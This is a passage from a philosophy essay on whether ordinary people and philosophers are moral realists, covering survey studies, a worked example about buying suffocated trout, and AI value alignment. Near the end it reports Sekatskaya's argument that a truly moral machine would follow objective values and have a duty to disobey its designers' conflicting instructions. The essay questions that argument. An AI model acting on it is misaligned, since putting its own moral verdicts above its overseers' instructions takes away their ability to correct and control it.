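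Asking about disagreement did not separate moral realists from cultural relativists. In 2004 Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues told children about Sarah, who thinks it is okay to hit other children, and Sophie, who thinks it is wrong. Every five-year-old and seven-year-old said that only one girl was right, as did 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds. But the pictures showed the girls standing face to face, which suggests that they belong to the same culture. If so, a cultural relativist would also say that only one of them is right, the one who agrees with the majority in that culture.

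Shaun Nichols avoided this in 2004 by describing two men from different cultures, each of whom says that everyone he knows agrees with him. Nichols excluded participants who were also relativists about ordinary physical facts. Across his five experiments, about a third of the remaining participants preferred the answer that there is no absolute truth about whether it is okay to hit people for no reason.

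Pölzler (2018), in *How to Measure Moral Realism*, also complains that researchers confused objectivity with universality. Someone may say that eating meat is wrong today but was not wrong for our early ancestors, because they would otherwise have starved, and think this is true whatever anyone believes. A realist can agree. Some participants may also have confused objectivity with certainty, and marked a statement about abortion as an opinion because they were unsure about abortion. Pölzler thinks later research suggests that this second confusion did not matter much in Goodwin and Darley's case. He is more troubled by the missing options, and because 62 per cent of the answers in their first experiment were "an opinion or attitude", which would be strange if most people were realists.

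### Teaching people the question first

Pölzler and Wright tried to correct these faults. They first taught participants to tell a moral claim, such as "Eating meat is morally wrong", from a claim about the nature of morality. They tested whether participants understood the distinction and explained it again to those who didn't. Then they offered secular and religious versions of realism alongside cultural relativism, individual subjectivism, error theory and non-cognitivism. Individual subjectivists hold that an act is wrong if the person judging it believes it is.

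Some tasks were about morality in general. In one, people chose whether moral facts are discovered, commanded by God, invented by cultures, invented by individuals, or illusions. Other tasks were about ten particular statements, such as that Martin Luther King was a righteous man. People first considered two members of one culture who disagreed about a statement. Anyone who said one of the two must be wrong then considered a disagreement between members of different cultures, so the researchers could separate realists from cultural relativists.

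The researchers recruited 172 people, partly online and partly at the College of Charleston in South Carolina. They excluded 55 for reasons such as rushing or copying their explanations from Wikipedia. Among the remaining 117 people, 77 per cent of answers about morality in general and 89 per cent of answers about particular statements were anti-realist. Fifty-nine people gave consistently anti-realist answers, and nobody gave consistently realist ones. The most common view of morality in general was cultural relativism (36 per cent of answers), and the most common view of the particular statements was individual subjectivism (42 per cent).

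Pölzler and Wright tested how much the improved options mattered by recounting their results the way earlier researchers had. They classed as a realist anyone who had said that one of two disagreeing people from the same culture must be wrong. The share of realist answers about particular statements rose from 11 to 40 per cent. This seems to me good evidence that the earlier studies overstated how many people are realists.

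It is harder to say whether the new figures are right. The researchers usually offered four anti-realist options and two realist ones, so anyone who guessed would probably look like an anti-realist. Some results are also hard to believe. About 28 per cent of answers were realist when the statement was that men who violently punish their children are cruel, but only 2 per cent were when it was about refusing to hire someone because of race. Americans are unlikely to regard racial discrimination as so much more a matter of opinion than beating children. The wording may have affected the answers. The statement about hiring said that discrimination is "not wrong", and the one about adultery, which got no realist answers, said that cheating out of boredom is permissible. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, cite earlier findings that people are more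 objectivist about statements that call something wrong than about statements that call something right.

### Did people understand?

Lance Bush and David Moss doubt that better options are enough. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics* (2020), they argue that most participants do not interpret such questions as researchers intend, and that existing methods are therefore unreliable. According to Pölzler and colleagues, almost half of the people in Bush and Moss's preliminary study connected moral objectivity with subjectivism or with differences in people's moral beliefs.

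The explanations Pölzler and Wright collected give some support to this worry, although the researchers read them as signs of understanding. One participant wrote that morality is "dependent on a person's personal opinion and the culture they grew up in". This could mean that culture makes moral claims true, or only that people get their moral opinions from their culture, which every realist accepts.

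Pölzler and colleagues tested for moral realism less directly. Realists should believe that we can make progress towards the objective truth about moral questions, know that truth, and be mistaken about it. The researchers asked 409 lay people, nearly all of them American, about these three things. On progress, for instance, people could say that we can come closer to the objective truth, that there is progress only from the perspective of particular cultures or individuals, or that there cannot be any. One group answered about morality and other subjects in general, and another about 18 particular statements. The researchers then repeated the study with 99 philosophers and philosophy students, whom they asked to set their theories aside.

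The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of objective progress, knowledge and error for the particular statements.

| Statements about | Lay people: progress | Lay people: knowledge | Lay people: error | Philosophers: progress | Philosophers: knowledge | Philosophers: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morality | 34 | 33 | 28 | 34 | 33 | 30 |
| Social conventions | 30 | 33 | 28 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
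| Personal preferences | 25 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Science | 54 | 68 | 46 | 83 | 90 | 79 |

Lay people treated moral statements much more like statements about talking with your mouth full than like statements about chemistry. But the bottom row is a reason to be cautious about these figures. In more than half of their answers about the scientific statements, which were that the Earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami and that water is H2O, lay people did not accept that somebody could be objectively wrong. Pölzler and colleagues reply that other researchers have also found many people who deny that science is objective, so the result may be genuine.

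A simpler explanation is that some people answered a different question. Someone who thinks chemists settled the formula for water long ago could sensibly answer "There cannot be progress" about it. A firm moral realist could give the same answer, for the same reason, about another of the statements, that it is wrong to sell children on the internet.

The philosophers' answers are more informative because they had much less trouble with the science questions. They still gave realist answers to only about a third of the moral questions. However, only 45 of them answered questions about particular statements, and one of the nine moral statements was about cleaning a bathroom with the American flag, where a realist can easily think there is no objective fact.

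### Looking beneath the answers

Brink had claimed in 1989 that moral thought and practice presuppose realism, whatever people say when asked. He said this claim about common sense was not a prediction about a "Gallup poll". Enoch takes a similar view, and does not think it matters much that many students call themselves relativists. A student may say in a seminar that morality is relative and then argue about an unfair grade as though there were a right answer.

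In *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (2021), Wagner and colleagues tried to measure the intuitions beneath people's explicit answers. They used an implicit association test, in which people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. People should be faster when two categories they associate share a key. In one version, 213 participants sorted words into "Morality", "Science (Objective)" and "Personal Preference (Subjective)". In the other, "Social Convention (Subjective)" replaced personal preference. People were faster when morality shared a key with preferences or conventions than when it shared one with science. The researchers conclude that people lean away from realism even in their implicit intuitions.

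This conclusion seems doubtful. Helping the needy and being polite are both ways of treating people, whereas conducting measurements is not, so people may group morality with convention because of their subject matter. The results for "rape" and "genocide" support this explanation. In the test, people associated both words more closely with personal preference than with science. But when the researchers asked directly whether raping a woman is wrong, and what kind of answer that question has, two thirds of the replies were realist. It is hard to believe that the same people secretly regard rape as a matter of taste. The labels "Objective" and "Subjective" were meant to keep people focused on that distinction, but someone sorting words quickly may hardly notice them.

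The direct questions in the same study are more useful. Averaged across four tasks, people gave realist answers about morality 39 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for conventions and 11 per cent for preferences, so they treated morality differently from convention. In the task about disagreement, the figure for morality rose to 60 per cent when the researchers counted only the questions that each participant regarded as moral.

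### What people hear when someone says "it's relative"

People may also have social reasons for their answers. Moss and colleagues told 210 Americans about "John", who had supposedly answered a survey. Half read that John thinks a moral disagreement can have at most one correct answer, and half read that he thinks each side can be correct by its own standards. Participants thought the relativist John was more tolerant and empathic and had a better character, and they preferred him as a neighbour or friend. When 200 others compared an objectivist and a relativist side by side, they again preferred the relativist but thought the objectivist took morality more seriously.

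The preference changed when the researchers asked about particular issues. In a study with 440 people and 44 moral statements, participants rated a relativist's character above an objectivist's if the person disagreed with them, and the reverse if the person agreed. The objectivist's advantage was especially large for incest between father and daughter, racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd.

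Moss and colleagues suggest that calling a moral question relative is a way of signalling that you will tolerate disagreement about it. When they asked people to answer in whatever way would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, the answers changed accordingly. But merely telling people that such a person would evaluate them did not change their answers. So people can use these answers as signals, but we don't know that they did so in the earlier surveys. If they did, a woman who says that both sides can be right about abortion may only mean that she won't condemn her neighbour, and she may still think her neighbour is mistaken.

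### What this does to the naive view, and to Mackie

Greene said that we are born moral realists. The surveys don't support him if he means realists about everything. Hardly anyone who answered them thought that every moral question has a single answer that is the same everywhere, the naive realist's fifth commitment. But many people seem to be realists about the gravest wrongs. Most gave realist answers to the question about rape, which is probably the closest thing in these studies to the sentence about slavery in 1800.

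There is much less evidence about the other commitments. Researchers have mostly asked whether people think moral truth depends on opinion, and have not asked whether people feel that they see wrongness or think it gives a planter a reason to stop regardless of what he wants. Someone could believe that her culture created morality and still experience its demands as inescapable.

A realist could respond by restricting the presumptive argument to grave wrongs. Pölzler would object that realism is a theory of all moral sentences, so someone who is a realist about only some of them is not a realist. He assumes that moral sentences have a determinate meaning and that they all have the same kind of meaning, two assumptions identified by the philosopher Michael Gill. But a person who thinks it is objectively true that rape is wrong believes in at least one moral fact, and realists need only some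 moral facts. The variation does raise a different problem for realists, because "wrong" may not work the same way every time people use it.

Pölzler and Wright suggest that if ordinary opinion creates a presumption at all, it now favours anti-realism. This is hard to accept, because the most popular views were relativism and subjectivism, and individual subjectivism implies that a planter who sincerely approved of slavery was right to call it permissible. We shouldn't presume that a view is true because people chose it from a list, and the same would apply to realism if they had chosen that. For most of history it seemed to nearly everyone that the Earth stood still. Opinion polls can weaken an argument that starts from how things seem to people, but they are not evidence about whether there are moral facts. The other arguments for realism, such as Enoch's argument from deliberation, don't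 depend on polls.

These findings may be a bigger problem for error theorists. If people who call an act wrong usually mean that it breaks the standards of their culture, much of what they say is true, and Mackie was wrong to accuse them of a general mistake. This would support Finlay's view that moral claims are relative to some standard or end. In Pölzler and Wright's study, about three quarters of the answers were that moral sentences are true or false, which counts against non-cognitivism.

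An error theorist can borrow Brink's reply and say that the mistake lies in how people argue and blame one another, not in what they tell psychologists. She can also follow Joyce and say it lies in the authority people give to morality, which these surveys did not measure. Both replies are reasonable, but like the realist's, they depend on a claim about ordinary thought that still needs evidence.

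### What philosophers believe

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers about their views, including moral realism, in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020. In the first, 931 philosophers replied, and 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism while 28 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. In the second, with 1,785 replies, the figures were 62 and 26 per cent. Bourget and Chalmers invited philosophers from many more departments the second time, so the difference may not show that anyone changed their mind.

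In 2020 they also asked about particular theories. Naturalist realism had 32 per cent support, non-naturalism 27 per cent, constructivism 21 per cent, expressivism 11 per cent and error theory 5 per cent.

These results don't contradict the low figures for philosophers in the 2022 study. That study included students and asked about specific issues such as flags and bathrooms. A philosopher can be a realist in general and still think that many particular questions have no objective answer. The PhilPapers questions also came without definitions, so constructivists could count themselves as either realists or anti-realists.

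The majority for realism counts against the idea that people accept realism only because they haven't thought about it. But it seems to be weak evidence that there are moral facts. We defer to doctors partly because we can see whether their patients recover, whereas nobody has a comparable way of checking whether metaethicists are right. People who already believe in moral facts may also be more likely to take up moral philosophy, which would raise the share of realists among specialists even if no argument had persuaded them.

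It is also unclear what someone who did want to defer should believe. Most philosophers accept realism, but about two thirds do not favour naturalism and nearly three quarters do not favour non-naturalism. If she followed the majority on each question, she would believe in moral facts but reject both main accounts of what they are.

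## From 2014: what each version implies for how to decide moral questions

Suppose Maria buys trout every Friday from a farm where workers kill the fish by leaving them on ice to suffocate. Biologists still argue about whether fish feel pain, but Maria has read some of the research and thinks trout probably do. She wonders whether she should stop buying them. Her metaethics affects how she should look for an answer, but it doesn't determine the answer, since some realists eat fish and some anti-realists don't.

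### How much a strong feeling counts

Maria visits the farm and watches the trout gasping, which strikes her as wrong. If she is a naive realist, that settles the question, because she has seen the wrongness. But fish don't scream, and many people who would be horrified by a suffocating puppy feel little when they watch a suffocating trout. The naive realist has to say either that these people correctly see that nothing is wrong or that they fail to see the wrongness, and she has no way of telling which.

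A robust realist can treat Maria's reaction as evidence that might mislead. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, a defence of realism posted on the forum LessWrong, discusses a test from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. He thinks a moral intuition needs independent support if the person has a stake in the matter, others disagree, emotion clouds her judgement, the circumstances encourage illusions, or the belief has a disreputable source. The post replies that such faults should usually make us trust an intuition less, not discard it. In the case of fish, the test counts against both sides, because Maria was upset and people who enjoy trout have a stake in thinking that trout don't matter.

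A naturalist would look more closely at the fish. If wrongness consists in frustrating needs, Maria should find out what trout need and what suffocation does to them. But Boyd's theory was about human goods, and she can't learn from biology whether a trout's needs count alongside a person's.

If Maria is an anti-realist, she can also test her reaction against the facts and her other attitudes. She is asking whether she would still mind the trout's suffering after thinking it over, not whether it is bad independently of what anyone thinks. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* objects that people who deliberate about eating meat are trying to discover the answer, not invent it. An anti-realist can partly agree, because people often have to discover what they care about.

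She may also find that she has asked several questions at once. ESRogs, a commenter on LessWrong, compares "right" to "north". In most places a compass points roughly towards the North Pole, but in Greenland the two directions differ enough that a traveller has to say which one he means. Similarly, "Is it wrong to buy trout?" might mean "Does it cause suffering?" or "Would decent people condemn it?", and those questions may have different answers.

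The two sides also disagree about whether intuition is a way to find the truth. *Debate* (Bentham's Bulldog, June 2025) opened an argument about this on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bentham's Bulldog argued that critics of intuition rely on it too. For example, people often judge that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all, and he says we know this is a mistake only through another intuition. *Morality isn't objective*, one of the replies, denied that intuition is a reliable way to reach the truth.

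That is a fair reply to someone who rejects all intuitions. But we can also check judgements about probability by counting how often things happen, and Maria has no comparable way to check whether trout matter.

### An equally careful friend

Maria's friend Tom has read the same research and thought about it just as carefully. He agrees that trout feel pain but thinks this gives nobody a reason to stop eating them. A naive realist would conclude that something is wrong with Tom. A refined realist would say that at most one of them is right, and that Maria should become less confident unless she has an independent reason to trust her own judgement over his.

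*Two Dogmas of LessWrong* claims to have such reasons in an easier case. Its author asked people on Twitter whether torturing infants for fun would be wrong even if nobody thought so, and 82.6 per cent said yes. A small poll of one person's readers is weak evidence, but even a good poll wouldn't help Maria, because people disagree much more about fish.

Anti-realists can treat Tom's opinion differently. In a comment on LessWrong, Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, compares moral disagreement to choosing a career. The fact that other people have become professional fighters doesn't make him reconsider his own career, since that life wouldn't suit him. But he takes notice of what people like him choose. On this view, Maria should ask whether Tom shares her basic values. If he does, his disagreement suggests she has overlooked something. If he has never cared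 about animals, it may have no bearing on what she should do.

This difference matters in practice. A realist can't dismiss Tom just because his values differ from hers, since his may be the correct ones.

### Dividing one's confidence

Maria may also be unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose she gives a 30 per cent chance to a theory on which all suffering counts, and a 70 per cent chance to one on which only creatures who can make agreements have moral claims. Each meal does 10 units of harm if the first theory is true and none if the second is. Her pleasure in the meal is worth 1 unit either way. The expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which outweighs her pleasure, so she should stop buying trout even though she thinks it is probably permissible. Philosophers dispute this method, partly because it is unclear how to compare units of harm across theories.

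Realists can easily explain what Maria is uncertain about. Garfinkel (2019) says in *Realism and Rationality* that committed anti-realists can't be uncertain in this way, because they think there are no facts about what we should do. Sepielli has suggested a substitute for this uncertainty. An anti-realist might be strongly in favour of blaming Maria a little, much as a realist might be very confident that she is doing something slightly wrong. Garfinkel doubts that degrees of approval obey the rules of probability, and without those rules Maria can't do her calculation.

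Gloor agrees that anti-realists need other concepts. Maria might not know what she would value after more reflection, or her values might not settle the question about trout. In the second case, she has nothing more to discover and has to decide how much to care. A realist may think it safest to stay uncertain until the evidence improves. Gloor thinks an anti-realist has to decide whether and how much to reflect, and that this is already a choice about values.

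Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, asks how realists can be confident that moral reality exists if they can't clearly see what it is like. This is a serious question for someone who is unsure about nearly all of morality, but less of a problem for a realist who is sure that torturing infants is wrong and unsure about the moral status of trout.

### What anti-realists have to give up

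Garfinkel thinks rejecting realism means giving up more than many people on LessWrong realise. Many of them call themselves anti-realists but also say that people should revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. He mentions a series of posts that attacks the idea of "shoulds" and then seems to conclude that you should do what you want. If there are no facts about what we should do, he says, it makes as much sense to conclude that we should all open souvenir shops. Gloor answers that the advice, which was never meant in the realist's sense, only reminds people that they can act on what they care about without proving that everyone must agree.

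Richard Ngo, another commenter, suggests that "If you want to understand the world, you should be a Bayesian" only means that Bayesian methods work best for that purpose. Anti-realists can accept this as a plain fact. Garfinkel replies that the supporting mathematics concerns thinkers with unlimited experience, so someone could accept the mathematics and still argue that creatures with short lives should use a more cautious rule. "Should" therefore seems to mean more than "works best." He is right that the mathematics doesn't settle which rule to use, but an anti-realist can say that the remaining dispute is about how much people mind being badly wrong.

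Bentham's Bulldog argues that anti-realists also have to give up the idea that some desires are foolish. He imagines a four-year-old who is willing to suffer agony later to have a triangular cookie. If the child knows all the relevant facts, anti-realists supposedly can't call this irrational. They can say the child will bitterly regret it, and that most people care about their futures. But they can't say he has a reason to care about his future whatever he wants now, and many people will think he obviously does.

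In the comments on the same post, the argument returned to whether reasons for belief are categorical, as Cuneo thinks, and nobody settled it.

### The wager for realism

Some people think they should act as if realism were true even if it probably isn't. Their argument resembles Pascal's wager about God:

1. If there are no irreducible facts about what we should do, nothing matters, so we lose nothing by acting as if there were.
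2. If there are such facts, what we do matters.
3. There is at least a small chance that there are.
4. So we should act as if there are.

In *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, Tomasik rejects the first premise because things can matter to us even if realism is false. A defender may answer that she meant a different kind of mattering, but then she needs to explain why only that kind should guide her choices. If Maria learned that there were no moral facts, she would probably still want her daughter to be safe, and she might still want the trout not to suffocate.

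The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also rejects the wager, though he too finds this kind of realism implausible. He imagines an offer that pays you a little if irreducible normative facts exist and has you and your family burned alive if they don't. Anyone who thinks nothing matters without such facts should accept the offer, however unlikely the facts are. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that few people really believe that premise.

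Some defenders of the wager have a better version, which claims that without moral facts they wouldn't know how to work out what mattered, rather than that nothing would matter. Anti-realists can suggest that they reflect on their own values, but this won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether those values are correct. Even so, the wager wouldn't help Maria decide what to do about trout, because it might be a moral fact that trout don't matter.

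### Telling a machine to do what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed what goal people should give a machine much more intelligent than they are. They could tell it to do what is morally right and leave it to work out what that is. Or they could tell it to do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, an idea he took from Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first instruction might correct mistakes that people would never notice, perhaps including one about fish. But it works only if there are moral facts, and those facts might require something people would hate. Bostrom suggested that if the machine found no suitable moral facts, it could follow people's considered wishes instead.

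In January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic leaves open which metaethics is correct, and uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. It says that people can try to be good without settling metaethics first, and thinks Claude can too.

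Companies often train their AI models on records of which answers people prefer. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that such records don't show what is right, because a person may choose an answer out of conviction, on a whim or because they misunderstood it. Moral realism wouldn't solve this problem even if it were true. Realists disagree about what the moral facts are, and we would still need a way to tell whether a machine had learned those facts or only our biases. For example, a machine that learned from what people buy might conclude that trout don't matter, when many shoppers have never thought about it.

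Spizzirri is right that realism by itself provides no method for getting from behaviour to correct values. Refined realists use reflective equilibrium to decide moral questions, but it starts from considered judgements rather than records of what people do.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, people and machines could discover the same truths, just as they can prove the same theorems. Sekatskaya therefore thinks if realism is true, a machine that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, and would have a duty to disobey any of their instructions that conflicted with those values.

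This requires that there are moral facts a machine could discover and that knowing them would move it to act. The naive realist thinks it would, but many refined realists deny that moral knowledge always motivates. Brink's slave trader knows that his trade is wrong and carries on, and a machine might likewise work out that suffocating trout is wrong and go on running the farm. Sekatskaya accepts that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, and that a free agent can choose to do wrong. So it's hard to see why such a machine would be sure to adopt the right values.

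Scanlon's view offers some support, since he thinks a rational agent is generally moved by what it takes to be a reason. But a machine could be very good at mathematics and planning without being rational in that sense. One could also define a moral agent as something that tries to do what is right. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly requires that a machine with an ethics of its own intend to do what is right according to principles it has worked out for itself. Defining moral agents this way would make Sekatskaya's claim easier to defend, but designers would still have to find out whether their machine was one, and its knowledge of the moral facts wouldn't settle that.
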